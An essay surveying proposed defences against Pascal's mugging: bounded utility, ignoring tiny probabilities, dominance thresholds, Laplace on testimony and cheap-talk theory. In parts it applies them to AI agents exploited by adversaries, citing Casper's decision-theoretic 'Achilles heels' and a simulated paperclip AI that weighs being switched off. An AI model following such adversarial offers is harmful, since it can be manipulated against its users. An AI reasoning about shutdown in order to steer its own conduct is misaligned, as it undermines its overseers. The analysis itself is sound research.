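If no outcome can be worse than a loss of B, refusing a threat has an expected loss of at most p × B, where p is the agent's credence that the threat is real. The agent therefore pays a cost c only if p is greater than c/B. With B at 10^9 and c at 5, p must be greater than five in a billion. If p is lower, the agent can refuse, however large a loss the sender threatens. The arithmetic is the same for a limit on how good an outcome can be.

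| Most that can be at stake | Probability needed to extract 5 | Most a sender can extract at one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 1 in a million | 5 |
| 1 billion | 5 in a billion | 1,000 |
| 1 quadrillion | 5 in a quadrillion | 1 billion |

The bound would have protected Pascal in Bostrom's story, who put the chance that the mugger would keep his promise at one in 10 quadrillion. It wouldn't protect an agent that gives every stranger's claim a one-in-a-million chance of being true. Such an agent would still pay anything up to 1,000. A sender who knows the bound will claim stakes at least that large, try to seem more credible, and ask for slightly less than the bound multiplied by the agent's probability. The bound still limits what he can get, which would otherwise have no maximum.

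*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* describes a cruder version in which the agent gives no value to any offer above the limit. With the limit at 20 billion, the agent would value an offer of 100 quadrillion at zero. A sender could then name a figure just under the limit, and the agent would ignore a real catastrophe that was too large. Treating any amount above the limit as equal to the limit avoids both problems.

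Choosing a number for the limit is harder. If an agent seeks its own pleasure, the limit could be the most pleasure it can feel in a second multiplied by the length of its life in seconds. But that figure would be too low if someone extended its life or increased its capacity for pleasure, and a mugger could offer to do either. An agent that wants to reduce human suffering has no such natural limit, because the number of humans may keep growing. A limit is easier to justify for money, since another $100,000 would have meant very little to Bill Gates when he was worth $90 billion. It doesn't follow that another 100,000 lives mean little once many people are already safe.

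Tarsney (2019), in *Exceeding Expectations*, points out that an agent can satisfy the usual axioms of rational choice, prefer saving more lives to saving fewer, and still maximise the expectation of any increasing function of the number saved, including one that levels off at a bound. But the axioms also allow much stranger preferences, such as preferring a 0.51 chance of saving ten lives to a 0.5 chance of saving 1,000. An agent can therefore have a bounded utility function without being irrational, but the axioms don't give it a reason to choose one.

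An immortal agent with a hard ceiling on its utility would eventually reach it. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* imagines such an agent living contentedly for a million years and then stopping, because nothing it could do would be worth anything more. A curve that approaches the ceiling without touching it prevents this. For example, if n lives have a utility of B × n/(n + B), with B at a billion, more lives are always better, but going from a trillion lives to a quadrillion adds only about as much as the first million did. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether the agent really values people less when there are many others, or whether its designer chose the curve to block muggings. Beckstead and Thomas's result raises another difficulty, because an agent that gives some weight to an unbounded theory and combines its theories by expected utility is no longer bounded.

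Artificial agents may have a bound for more ordinary reasons. In reinforcement learning, a system learns from numerical rewards and usually discounts later ones. If no reward is more than 1 and each step's reward counts 0.99 times as much as the previous step's, the discounted total cannot exceed 1/(1 − 0.99), or 100.

In *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, Casper (2020) considers systems without such a guarantee. He hypothesizes that a highly capable AI could have a stable fault in its decision-making that seldom matters in normal use but leads to obviously bad choices when an adversary exploits it. One example is the St. Petersburg game, in which a pot of $2 doubles every time a coin lands heads, and the player takes the pot at the first tails. The expected winnings are infinite (1 + 1 + 1 + ...), so an agent that values money linearly and accepts an endless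 future would pay any finite amount to play. Discounting doesn't help if the expected rewards grow faster than the discount shrinks them. An agent that has just won could also be persuaded to give up its winnings and pay a fee to play again, and to keep doing so forever.

Casper surveys puzzles and doesn't test any system. The game also depends on an opponent who could pay any sum. If the opponent has $2^40, or about $1.1 trillion, the game is worth only $41. An agent would have to overlook this limit before the game could ruin it, just as the mugger's victim has to overlook how little a stranger can probably do. The paper doesn't discuss Pascal's mugging, and it establishes only that general competence doesn't guarantee that an agent's expected values converge, so a designer who wants them to converge has to ensure it.

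Casper also considers bounded goals, which the paper calls satiable, for an AI that thinks it may be in a simulation. Such an AI has a reason to behave, because the people running the simulation could switch it off. If its goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, it may ignore this risk even when it thinks a simulation quite likely, since it could make vastly more paperclips in the real world. If the value of paperclips levels off, the simulated case makes up a larger share of its expected utility and affects what it does. A bound therefore changes how the agent treats every remote possibility of great value, including ones that no mugger has mentioned.

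### Ignoring small probabilities

The agent could instead treat any probability below some cut-off ε as zero. The size of the harm the mugger threatens then makes no difference as long as the agent's probability that he is telling the truth is below ε. If that probability is higher and utility is unbounded, the size counts in full. Suppose ε is one in a billion and the agent gives the mugger a one in 900 million chance of telling the truth. The agent will then pay whatever he asks, provided he threatens a large enough harm.

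*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* uses a twenty-sided die to argue against treating small probabilities as zero. Suppose a friend ignores any probability of 1/20 or less. You offer him a game in which he wins a penny if the die shows 1 to 19 and owes you an enormous sum if it shows 20. By his rule he can't lose, so he plays. The chance of rolling at least one 20 is 64 per cent in twenty rolls and over 99 per cent in a hundred. Lowering the cut-off to one in a million leaves him open to the same game with a million-sided die and more rolls.

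The essay calls this a money pump, the usual name for a series of deals that an agent accepts one by one and that leaves it worse off. Strictly, a money pump guarantees the loss, whereas the friend has a 64 per cent chance of ruin over twenty rolls. His best defence is to apply the cut-off to the whole series. Since 64 per cent is well above 1/20, he should decline to play twenty rolls. This works only if he knows how many rolls there will be. If you offer him one roll at a time and never say when you will stop, he has to decide which future rolls to count with the present one, and his cut-off doesn't determine which.

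Real risks can also add up while each stays below the cut-off. Suppose an agent with a cut-off of one in a million faces a danger that has a nine in ten million chance of killing everyone each day. It ignores the danger every day, and over thirty years it accepts a total risk of about 1 per cent. A sender could exploit this by keeping each demand or hazard below the cut-off.

An agent can also divide a risk on its own, by describing it in more detail. In a lottery with ten million tickets and one winner, an agent that ignores probabilities below one in a million would conclude that no ticket will win. According to *Bounding the Long Tail*, Razdan's preprint on protecting AI agents from offers of huge, improbable rewards, the economist Kenneth Arrow rejected a universal cut-off partly for this reason. Razdan prefers a version by the philosopher Nicholas Smith, in which the cut-off can vary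 between decisions but can't exceed the probability of the most likely outcome.

Smith's condition works for the lottery, since the cut-off can't exceed one in ten million and so excludes no ticket. But it doesn't prevent smaller mistakes of the same kind. Suppose there is a 0.5 chance that nothing happens, and the other 0.5 is spread evenly over five million ways for a dam to fail. The condition allows any cut-off up to 0.5, and a cut-off of one in a million would exclude every way for the dam to fail. The agent needs a rule for grouping outcomes as well as a cut-off.

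Razdan contributes a way to choose ε. Any physical agent has some chance of a serious cognitive failure, such as faulty hardware, corrupted software, hallucinated input or successful deception. An engineer could estimate this chance from the failure rates of the components, and Razdan suggests that it might be 10^-10 or less in a well-designed system. According to Razdan, if a hypothesis is less likely than such a failure, the failure will always better explain any evidence that seems to support the hypothesis, so no amount of data can make the hypothesis more probable than the failure. An agent that takes the hypothesis seriously must take its own unreliability more seriously, which undermines the reasoning that led it to consider the hypothesis. Razdan concludes that the agent should ignore anything less probable than its own failure.

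This would make the cut-off less arbitrary, but the argument has a gap. A malfunction could produce any of a huge number of experiences, so it is usually unlikely to produce any particular one. Suppose a hypothesis has a probability of 10^-12 and a malfunction has a probability of 10^-10. The agent then observes something that the hypothesis guarantees but that a malfunction would produce only one time in a million. The hypothesis is now 10,000 times as probable as a malfunction, and the agent was wrong to ignore it.

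Razdan's argument is much stronger when the failure is deception, because a deceiver chooses what the agent sees and can match whatever the hypothesis predicts. But deception is far more common than one in 10 billion. If the cut-off is set at the rate of lying, and one message in a hundred is a lie, the agent will ignore a 1 in 200 chance of a flood. If the cut-off leaves deception out, the argument no longer covers the case where it is strongest. Razdan needs an estimate of how likely this sender is to be lying, which depends on the sender rather than the agent.

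It also doesn't follow that the agent can ignore a hypothesis because another explanation is more likely. Most smoke alarms that go off are responding to toast or a low battery, but it is still sensible to look for a fire. The agent's choice should depend on what is at stake under each explanation, and the possibility that it is malfunctioning doesn't imply that paying and refusing would be equally good if it were.

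A more reliable agent can use a lower cut-off, so a sender who knows the rule needs less credibility to exploit it. Razdan suggests that a committee of independent agents could safely consider smaller probabilities than any one of them, because a majority is unlikely to fail together. A mugger could then rob the committee more easily than any one member, unless the committee was also better at recognising a bluff. Razdan allows designers to set ε higher than the failure rate, and recommends a bound on utility and a prior probability of malicious offers, updated by experience, as extra protection. Those additions would provide much of the agent's protection. The preprint contains no experiments, and Razdan leaves for later research how different cut-offs would affect agents in simulated environments with deceivers.

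### A threshold from uncertainty about everything else

Tarsney derives a limit on long shots without telling the agent to ignore anything. He proposes that rationality requires only that the agent avoid stochastically dominated options. One option stochastically dominates another if it offers at least as high a chance of reaching each payoff level, and a higher chance of reaching some level. Suppose one ticket pays $1 if a fair coin lands heads, and another pays $2 if it lands tails. Both give an even chance of at least $1, but only the second gives any chance of $2, so it dominates the first. Almost every decision theory accepts that choosing a dominated option is irrational.

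By itself, the rule is very permissive. For example, a gamble with a 0.5 chance of saving two lives and a 0.5 chance of losing one has a better chance than doing nothing of achieving at least +2, but a worse chance of achieving at least 0. Neither option dominates the other, so the agent may choose either.

This changes if the agent cares about the total amount of value in the world and is very unsure what that total is. For any given level of total value, winning the gamble lifts the world over that level if the rest of the world was less than two units short of it, and losing drops the world below it if the rest of the world was less than one unit above. When the agent's uncertainty is spread widely, a range two units wide is about twice as probable as a neighbouring range one unit wide. Since winning and losing are equally likely, the gamble raises the chance of reaching the level. If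 that holds for every level, the gamble dominates and the agent must take it. Tarsney shows that it holds if the probability density never changes by more than a factor of two over any three units. This requires the agent's uncertainty to be wide enough, and the probability of very high and very low totals to fall off slowly enough.

The rule follows expected value closely when the chance of success is moderate, and less closely when it is tiny. Tarsney supposes that the agent is 95 per cent sure that the background total lies within 500 lives of some central figure. The agent can take a gamble with a 0.5 chance of losing one life and a chance p of saving two. Expected value favours the gamble when p is above 0.25, and dominance requires it when p is above about 0.25226. If the gamble could save 2,000 lives instead, expected value favours it when p is above 0.00025, but dominance doesn't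 require it until p reaches about 0.003, roughly twelve times as high, so the agent is free to decline when p is between those two values.

When an agent must choose between saving one life for certain and a tiny chance of saving an astronomical number, there is a threshold probability below which no prize is large enough to require taking the chance. The threshold is roughly one divided by the width of the agent's uncertainty about the true total, which Tarsney measures by the narrowest range with an even chance of containing that total. Tarsney thinks this width should be at least a billion lives, which puts the threshold at about one in a billion. The threshold applies to outcomes taken together, so dividing one risk into many doesn't avoid it. It also changes with the size of the certain benefit the agent would give up.

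If giving in to the mugger means losing 5 lives, the threshold is a probability of around five in a billion. That is about what a utility bound of 10^9 gave, and it has the same weakness. An agent that gives the mugger one chance in a million must give in, and must keep doing so until he demands about 1,000 lives. The threshold would be even lower for an agent less sure how much value there is. Tarsney argues that a reasonable agent should be very unsure, because nobody knows an upper limit on the size of the universe, and that a width of a billion is conservative. At a width of 10^20, even Pascal, who gives the mugger one chance in 10 quadrillion, would have to give in. The mugger can do little to widen the agent's uncertainty, though, because a story that the agent barely believes hardly affects the middle half of its estimates.

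It may seem absurd that what the agent should do about a man in an alley depends on how many happy creatures live in distant galaxies. Wilkinson used a very similar dependence, on the ancient Indus Valley instead of distant galaxies, to argue that refusing long shots is absurd. Tarsney answers with a story about Methuselah, the only conscious being there will ever be, who can have 100 happy years for certain or a 0.1 chance of 1,500. Either choice seems reasonable. But if he also has a box that will later add or subtract a random number of years, typically thousands, the first option no longer guarantees him 100 years, and the gamble gives him a better chance of reaching a total of 100 years, or any other total. Tarsney thinks Methuselah should then clearly gamble, and that the distant galaxies put an agent who cares about total value in the same position.

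The story is persuasive about Methuselah, who will live through whatever the box gives him. It is less clear that someone who wants to help the people in front of him should add their lives to a total he will never learn. Tarsney accepts that someone who does so may have to take some gambles at odds of a billion to one or longer, and regards this as a discovery about rational choice rather than an objection to the rule. When the probability is below the threshold, that person may either refuse the mugger or pay, because neither option dominates the other.

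## The view that the size of a claim counts against the sender

Some writers keep the agent's values and decision rule but make the discount depend on the sender, unlike a ceiling on utility, a probability cut-off or a leverage penalty, which work the same way whoever is speaking. If a liar has more reason than an honest person to name a huge number, the size of the number is evidence that the sender is lying, and the agent should believe the sender less as the number grows.

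The French mathematician Laplace used this reasoning against Pascal's Wager long before anyone described the mugging. His argument appears in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (English translation 1902), which grew out of a lecture he gave in 1795. The chapter on testimony starts with a simpler case.

### A witness with a stake in the draw

An urn holds 1,000 numbered tickets and somebody draws one. A witness who tells the truth nine times in ten announces that it was number 79. He may lie, but Laplace assumes for now that he can't be mistaken. There are two ways in which he could come to make this announcement:

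- Number 79 came up and he told the truth. The probability is 1/1,000 × 9/10 = 9/10,000.
- Another number came up, he lied, and he happened to pick 79 out of the 999 false answers. The probability is 999/1,000 × 1/10 × 1/999 = 1/10,000.

The first is nine times as likely as the second, so the probability that the ticket was number 79 is 9/10, the same as the witness's general truthfulness. Number 79 had only one chance in 1,000 of coming up, but this doesn't lower the probability, because a liar was just as unlikely to choose it.

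Now suppose the witness has a large stake on number 79 and his credit will improve if people think it won. When he lies, he is no longer equally likely to pick any of the false answers, and Laplace supposes that he picks 79 one time in nine. The probability of the second case rises to 999/1,000 × 1/10 × 1/9 = 111/10,000, and the probability that the ticket was number 79 falls to 9/(9 + 111) = 9/120, or 7.5 per cent. The stake might also make him more careful to report number 79 truthfully when it does come up. Even if he always did so, the probability would rise only to 10/121, or about 8.3 per cent.

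Before the witness speaks, the odds on number 79 are 1 to 999. The announcement would have a likelihood ratio of 8,991 if he had no stake, and the stake cuts this to 81. A ratio of 81 is still strong evidence for what he says. It raises the probability of number 79 from 0.1 per cent to 7.5 per cent, even though he has an obvious motive to lie.

Laplace then replaces the tickets with 999 black balls and one white ball, and the witness announces that the white ball came out. He has no stake this time, but if the ball was black there is only one lie he can tell. The probability that the ball was white is therefore 9/1,008, or about 0.9 per cent, and with a million balls it would be about nine in a million. So the improbability of the claim weakens the witness's word in this urn but not in the urn of tickets. McGrew (2025) makes the same distinction in *Low Prior Probability and Witness Reliability*.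 A witness loses no credibility by reporting an outcome that was improbable only because it was specific, such as the winning number in a fair lottery.

A mugger also names a specific number, but he doesn't deserve the same treatment as the lottery witness, because liars don't choose numbers at random. How much the number counts against him depends on how often a liar would choose it, and probability theory can't supply that figure. In *On the Probability of Testimonies*, Laplace concedes that it would be very hard to put a witness's particular motives into a formula.

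### Craig's argument and the highest ticket

Laplace answers a version of Pascal's argument that the mathematician Craig had put in geometric form. In Craig's version, witnesses report that God has promised infinitely many happy lives to anyone who obeys a certain instruction. However weak their testimony is, its probability multiplied by an infinite good is infinite, so everyone should obey.

Laplace compares these witnesses to one who announces that the highest number in a very full urn has come up, and who has a great interest in people believing it. The tickets stand for the numbers of happy lives that somebody might promise. Laplace supposes that a witness who lies will name the highest ticket half the time. Let n be the number of tickets and v the witness's truthfulness. The highest ticket comes up and he reports it with probability v/n. Another ticket comes up and he falsely names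 the highest with probability (n − 1)/n × (1 − v) × 1/2. Dividing the first by the sum of the two gives

P(highest ticket) = v / (v + (1 − v)(n − 1)/2)

When v is 0.9 and n is 1,000, this is about 0.018. Multiplying it by the 1,000 lives promised gives the promise a value of about 17.7 happy lives. The table compares this witness with an equally truthful one who has no favourite number.

| Tickets, and happy lives promised | Belief, no favourite | Expected lives | Belief, liar names the highest half the time | Expected lives |
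|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | 9 | 0.67 | 6.7 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 90 | 0.15 | 15.4 |
| 1,000 | 0.9 | 900 | 0.018 | 17.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9 | 900,000 | 0.000018 | 18.0 |

In the last column, the value of the promise rises toward a limit of 2v/(1 − v), which is 18 lives. Laplace gives only an upper bound on the probability, 1/(1 + n(1 − v)/2), which is slightly looser and would let the value approach 20. He concludes that infinity disappears from the product, and that this destroys Pascal's argument.

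Laplace's method does remove the infinity. But a person who had to give up the pleasures of a single life for a promise worth 18 happy lives still ought to accept. The promise is worth less than one life only when the witness tells the truth less than a third of the time. For a stranger in an alley who tells the truth about such matters one time in a million, the limit is 0.000002 lives, which is too little to justify the sacrifice. The method thus caps what a sender can extract by raising his number, but the level of the cap depends on how honest he is.

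The urn is also an imperfect model of a promise. If the tickets showed how many happy lives people will actually receive, a false claim to have drawn the highest ticket would mean that another ticket had been drawn, worth about n/2 lives on average. The calculation works only if a false promise brings nothing. This is a reasonable assumption about a mugger, but it means that the tickets represent possible claims, each of which is either true or worthless.

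### More witnesses

An agent that counts the size of a claim against the sender still needs a way to recognise a huge claim that is true. An agent that uses the leverage penalty can fail to do so, because it can go on disbelieving what it sees. Laplace allows evidence to accumulate. He says that nobody would believe a man who reported throwing a hundred dice that all landed on the same face, which has a probability of about one in 10^77. If we had watched the throw ourselves, we would first examine all the circumstances and ask other people what they saw, but he thinks we should accept it without hesitation if everything agreed.

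Agreement between witnesses is strong evidence because liars seldom tell the same lie by accident. Laplace considers a ticket drawn from an urn of a hundred and two witnesses, one truthful nine times in ten and the other seven times in ten, who both say it was number 2. If both were lying, each would have had to pick number 2 from the 99 tickets that were not drawn. The probability that number 2 was drawn is therefore 2,079/2,080. McGrew likewise finds that independent agreement can restore credibility that a witness lost by reporting something improbable.

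Two muggers don't give each other this kind of support. Both would name a gigantic number whether or not it was true, so their agreement is much less surprising. Suppose two witnesses independently announce the highest of 1,000 tickets. Each tells the truth nine times in ten and names the highest ticket half the time when he lies. Each announcement has a likelihood ratio of 18, so together they have a ratio of 324. Belief that the witnesses are right rises to about 24 per cent, and as n grows the value of the promise approaches 324 lives instead of 18. A third such witness would raise the limit to 5,832.

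That would get around the cap only if the liars hadn't spoken to each other. Laplace warns that their agreement is much weaker evidence if they have. In Hiller and Hasan's dialogue, the colleagues who back the mugger's offer all work for the same Boss, so Pascal has no reason to treat them as separate witnesses. If they always repeat the mugger's story, their testimony adds no evidence for it.

### A probability given before the offer

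Bostrom's mugger avoids Laplace's calculation by asking for a probability before he names his number. Baumann objects to this order with his number games, in which the player who goes second can always win.

One can state the mistake in terms of the order of "every" and "some". The mugger relies on the following claim:

for every probability p above zero, there is some number m such that p × m > c

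This is true, but so is the claim that for every number there is a larger one, and it doesn't follow that some number is larger than every number. If the probability depends on the promise, the mugger needs something stronger:

there is some number m such that p(m) × m > c

Pascal can consistently deny this by holding that p(m) × m is less than c for every m, so that the probability he assigns to the promise falls at least as fast as the promise grows. Bostrom's Pascal reasoned in much this way while the mugger was still offering money. A sender with limited resources is less likely, perhaps ten times less likely, to be able to deliver ten times as much.

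This shows that the mugger's inference is invalid, but not that Pascal's probabilities ought to fall so fast. According to *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, Baumann calls a probability that is independent of the promise "extremely implausible" without further argument. The essay tries to supply the missing argument. The mugger could promise infinitely many amounts, and if Pascal gave each of them at least the same minimum probability, the total would be infinite. However, the probabilities don't have to add up to 1, because the possibilities don't exclude one another. A real magician would keep the promise whether it was for ten days or eleven.

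The essay also argues that nobody can give a probability that "any" statement by the mugger will be true, since he might say something undecidable, such as a claim about whether a certain computer program ever halts. That seems right if "any" covers every possible statement. But the mugger promises only days of happiness, and Pascal can judge how likely that promise is to be true.

A more serious difficulty is that Bostrom's mugger asks how likely he is to keep every promise he might make, not just some promise. If Pascal answers one in 10 quadrillion, the probability that the mugger would keep a promise of 1,000 quadrillion days can't be lower, because keeping every promise includes keeping that one. Pascal has therefore agreed to a minimum probability that holds for every m, and changing the order of the quantifiers no longer helps him. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* objects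 to Baumann on similar grounds, since the same magic would deliver any amount.

This view is much older than the mugging. Laplace quotes John Locke, who held that the strangeness of an event is no reason to doubt good testimony when the event suits the aims of someone with the power to change the course of nature. Locke thought the strangeness might even make such an event easier to believe. Laplace thought that Locke, though a great philosopher, had badly misunderstood the matter.

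Pascal could answer that every possible being has some limit to its powers. He would then give a positive probability to each finite limit and zero to unlimited power, so his belief in the mugger's promises could fall as they grew larger. Hiller and Hasan's mugger objects that anything possible deserves a probability above zero. Pascal would at least have to explain why no experience could persuade him that someone's powers were unlimited.

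Pascal has a simpler way out, which is to lower his probability when he hears the offer. Hiller and Hasan's Pascal is reluctant to give a figure because he fears that the mugger will then promise something so extravagant that he would want to lower it. The mugger replies that he can lower it, because he will have learned something by hearing the promise. Bostrom's Pascal overlooks this. His earlier probability is a perfectly good estimate of the mugger's powers before the offer, but he makes his choice after learning that a man who wants his wallet has named 1,000 quadrillion days. He therefore needs the probability that the mugger has these powers given that he said so, which is Laplace's question about the witness.

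### Senders who name the largest number they can

One proposed answer to the mugging is a four-step argument from online discussions. In this argument, a "maximizing" sender is one who picks his number to beat any rival threat.

1. The greater the threatened harm, the more likely it is that the sender is maximizing.
2. As the harm grows, the probability that he is maximizing approaches 1.
3. As that probability approaches 1, the probability that his claim is true approaches 0.
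4. Once he is likely enough to be maximizing, it is more probable that paying him will cause the disaster than that refusing will.

The first step is a claim about how people behave, and it could be false. Suppose one sender in a million is capable, and that capable senders and bluffers alike threaten a million people half the time, a billion a quarter of the time, a trillion an eighth of the time, and so on. Every claim then has the same one-in-a-million chance of being true, and an agent that updates naively makes no mistake. Size counts against the sender only if bluffers favour large numbers more than capable senders do. That is plausible for 3^^^^3, because people write down such numbers to impress one another, and it is hard to see why a real threat would involve one.

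Even if the first three steps are right, they don't protect the agent, because they leave open how fast the probabilities change. Suppose that the chance of a sender not maximizing is one divided by the square root of his number, and that senders who aren't maximizing tell the truth one time in a thousand. Counting only those senders, a threat against a million people has one chance in a million of being true, and expected stakes of 1. A threat against a trillion has one chance in a billion, and expected stakes of 1,000. At 10^18 people, the expected stakes are a million. As the number grows, the agent becomes almost certain that the sender is maximizing and that he is lying, but it still pays.

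The fourth step would repair this. If the agent thought paying was the more dangerous choice, a larger number would only give it more reason to refuse. The argument for this step is that a sender whose number is unrelated to the truth has invited the agent to look for evidence and offered none, so the harm he describes should become less believable than if he had said nothing. On this view, if someone hands the agent a printout of a number so long that it took a printer ten years to produce, the agent should think harm of that size is less likely than it did before.

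But a threat can be false without the opposite threat being true. If an urn holds only two tickets and a witness lies about which one was drawn, we can infer that it was the other. If a mugger is bluffing, though, most likely nothing will happen whatever the agent does. To think that paying is more dangerous than refusing, the agent would have to consider beings who kill people because somebody gave in to a mugger more likely than beings who carry out their threats, and the size of the number gives it no reason to do so.

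### How far distrust can lower belief

The harder question is how much the agent can discount a claim at all because of the sender's motives. Suppose that capable senders always report their threats truthfully. Write P(real) for the probability, before anyone has spoken, that this sender is capable and has a threat of size m. Bayes' rule then gives

P(real, given the claim) = P(real) × 1 / P(claim)

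The 1 is there because a capable sender with this threat is certain to announce it. P(claim) is the overall probability of hearing this claim, from capable senders and bluffers together, and it can't be more than 1. The result therefore can't be less than P(real). In the worst case, every bluffer makes exactly the same claim, so hearing it leaves the agent's belief unchanged. Distrust of the sender can cancel any increase in belief from the claim, but it can't lower belief below where it started.

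This floor is too high to stop the mugger if the prior probability falls slowly as the claimed number of victims grows. Suppose the agent thinks there is one chance in a trillion that a given stranger can kill 100 trillion people and intends to do so if refused. However weak the threat is as evidence, the expected stakes are at least 100, so the agent pays 5 to avoid them. A complexity-based prior makes the problem much worse, because the probability it gives to the power to kill 3^^^^3 people is tiny but still far larger than one in 3^^^^3.

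Laplace's promise levels off at 18 lives only because his tickets are equally likely. The odds in his example are the product of two factors:

odds on the highest ticket = 1/(n − 1) × 2v/(1 − v)

The first factor comes from the even prior over tickets and shrinks as the promise grows. The second comes from the witness and, with v at 0.9, stays at 18 however many tickets there are. To see how much the result depends on the even prior, suppose instead that the highest ticket always has one chance in 1,000 of coming up, even when the urn holds a million tickets. The witness is as self-interested as before, but belief stays at about 0.018 for every n. The expected value is then 17,700 lives for a promise of a million and 17.7 million for a promise of a billion.

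The argument still depends on the witness's motives. With an even prior and a liar who has no favourite number, belief stays at 0.9 and the value of the promise grows without limit. Laplace needs the prior to fall in proportion to the number of lives, and liars to keep favouring the highest number as n grows. With a real urn, the first condition is a fact about the tickets. No such draw determines how many people a mugger can kill, so the agent needs another reason for its prior to fall so fast. The leverage penalty would supply one, but the agent would then be relying on a built-in limit as well as on distrust of the sender.

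Distrusting the sender helps least when the claim doesn't depend on the sender's word. In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021), the mugger asks a descendant of Pascal to buy him a pint. He relies on plausible facts about how long humanity might last and how many people might live, and on realistic estimates of the minute chance that an everyday act could affect them all, rather than on a claim to magic powers. The descendant may be sure that the mugger only wants a drink, but he could have found the same facts on his own, so P(real) is already high enough to make the expected stakes large.

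The sender's interest still matters in such a case, because he decides which facts to mention. Someone who wants a pint will explain how buying one might benefit future generations and leave out how it might harm them. Hiller and Hasan accept that Balfour's argument survives unless the remote effects of the other choice balance those of buying the pint, though they think some of them do. Pascal would have to look for the missing facts himself, and he can't predict what he will find from his opinion of the man in the pub.

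### Claims that true senders would seldom make

The floor depends on the assumption that a capable sender always announces his threat. If he usually wouldn't, the announcement can lower belief in the threat. Laplace shows this with an urn that contains two numbers, each equally likely to be drawn. A witness who tells the truth four times in ten says that number 1 was drawn. Belief that it was drawn falls from 1/2 to 4/10, because he is more likely to say "number 1" when the other number was drawn. With three numbers in the urn, the same witness raises belief from 1/3 to 4/10, because his lies are divided between two false answers. Whether a claim raises or lowers belief depends only on whether people would make it more often when it is true or when it is false.

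Hiller and Hasan make an argument of this kind when they say that a being with the mugger's powers would hardly need to ask for Pascal's wallet. They conclude that the mugger's testimony should not raise Pascal's belief in what the mugger says, contrary to what Bostrom and Yudkowsky suggest.

Suppose that a being with the mugger's powers would ask a man in an alley for his wallet one time in a billion, and a man without those powers would do so one time in a million. The request then makes the powers a thousand times less likely. If Pascal put them at one in a quadrillion beforehand, he should now put them at one in a quintillion. This is well below the floor, and a fixed discount of this size would have defeated the offer that Bostrom's mugger made. But the mugger can offset the discount by promising a thousand times as many days.

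The discount has to keep growing with the promise, or the mugger can offset it by promising more. A being who can produce any amount of money has no use for the 10 livres in the wallet, but a being a trillion times more powerful has about the same reason not to ask for them. So the discount based on the wallet stops increasing once the promise is beyond anything a human could deliver.

There may be better reasons why the most powerful senders would seldom make the largest claims. Someone who could kill 3^^^^3 people could also prove that he had unusual powers, and then he wouldn't need the agent to take his word. He could also threaten far fewer people than he is able to kill. If a threat against a thousand is easier to believe and is enough to get five dollars, he has no reason to mention 3^^^^3. In that case nearly everyone who does mention it is bluffing, and the agent's belief in the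 threat might fall as fast as the claimed number rises.

But a capable sender would keep his claim small only if he expected the agent to believe small claims more readily. If the agent does, bluffers have the same reason to keep their claims small. How often liars and honest senders name a given number therefore depends on how the agent decides what to believe, so the agent can't treat those frequencies as fixed in advance, like the number of tickets in Laplace's urn.

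## The view that claims must be read as moves in a game

Game theorists treat a liar's claim as a strategic choice rather than a fixed habit. A bluffer chooses his claim based on how he expects the agent to respond, and the agent should interpret the claim based on how it expects bluffers to choose. Because each choice depends on the other, game theorists solve for both together by looking for an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no party could do better by changing only its own strategy. The agent still updates by Bayes' rule, but it derives its likelihoods from the incentives of those making the threats.

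The simplest argument of this kind works backward from the end of the game. Once Bostrom's mugger has the wallet, he has no selfish reason to keep his promise, whatever its size, so Pascal can refuse without considering the size. But Pascal can't be certain the mugger is selfish. If he assigns a probability of one in 10 quadrillion to the mugger being a magician who keeps his promises, the size of the promise matters again. Pascal therefore has to consider more than one type of mugger and ask what each type would say.

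### Messages that cost nothing

Economists call a message cheap talk if it costs nothing to send and nobody can check it. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, study a well-informed sender who gives a message to a receiver, whose action then affects them both. They show that in equilibrium the sender divides the range of possible facts into intervals and reports, in effect, only which interval the truth lies in. Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected some errors in the proof that such equilibria exist, but the theorem stands.

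Suppose a forecaster knows how high a river will rise, and every height from 0 to 100 centimetres is equally likely. The town wants a wall exactly as high as the flood. The forecaster lives beside the river and wants the wall 10 centimetres higher than that. The town can't trust his exact figures, because if it did, he would add 10 to each. But it can trust him to say whether the flood will be above or below 30 centimetres. If he says "low", the town builds to 15 centimetres, the middle of the lower range, and if he says "high", it builds to 65. When he expects a flood of exactly 30 centimetres, he would like a wall of 40, and both walls miss that by 25. He prefers the low wall for any lower flood and the high wall for any higher one, so he has no reason to lie.

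With these preferences, a free message can't convey anything finer than the two-way report. If the forecaster wanted 25 extra centimetres or more, even that would fail, because he would say "high" whatever he expected. The town would then ignore him and build to 50. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium. Crawford (2019), in *Deceived while Rational*, explains that one always exists, and that no other kind exists when the parties' preferences are far enough apart.

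The forecaster is credible when he says "low" because he wants a lower wall for a lower flood. A mugger, however, wants the agent to pay whether or not he can kill anyone. If the agent were more willing to pay after a threat against a billion people than after a threat against a thousand, every sender who could choose his words would threaten a billion, and the agent would have no reason to treat that threat as special. If all senders choose freely, the agent must in equilibrium be equally willing to pay after any claim they actually make, so the claim can't affect what it does.

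The agent then has to decide using what it believed before it received the threat. It should comply if the share of capable senders, multiplied by the average harm they would do, exceeds the loss from complying. An agent that already expected enough harm will therefore still comply, which is the same limit that applied to distrust.

### When exaggeration can be discounted

The theory of pure cheap talk doesn't explain why people exaggerate. If the choice of message doesn't itself affect the sender's payoff and everyone understands what each message means, senders can use "a thousand" or "ten" to mean ten with the same result. The theory also doesn't explain why exaggeration works, since a receiver who knows the sender's strategy makes no errors on average. Economists have explained both by supposing that lying itself makes the sender worse off, or that some listeners are credulous.

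*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) considers a sender who wants to seem higher on some scale than he is. Each further step from the truth hurts him more than the last, perhaps because an audit might catch him, falsifying accounts takes time, or he dislikes lying. In the equilibria Kartik studies, senders low on the scale all exaggerate, but by amounts that keep their claims distinct, so the receiver can work out the truth from each claim. They exaggerate anyway because the receiver would mark down an honest claim too, and conclude that the sender was lower than he is.

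Near the top of the scale, senders run out of higher claims to make, so they all claim to be at the very top and the receiver can no longer work out exactly where each one is. How many senders do this depends on how much they lose by lying. If they lose a lot, claims stay close to the truth, but if they lose almost nothing, nearly everyone exaggerates wildly and the receiver learns little.

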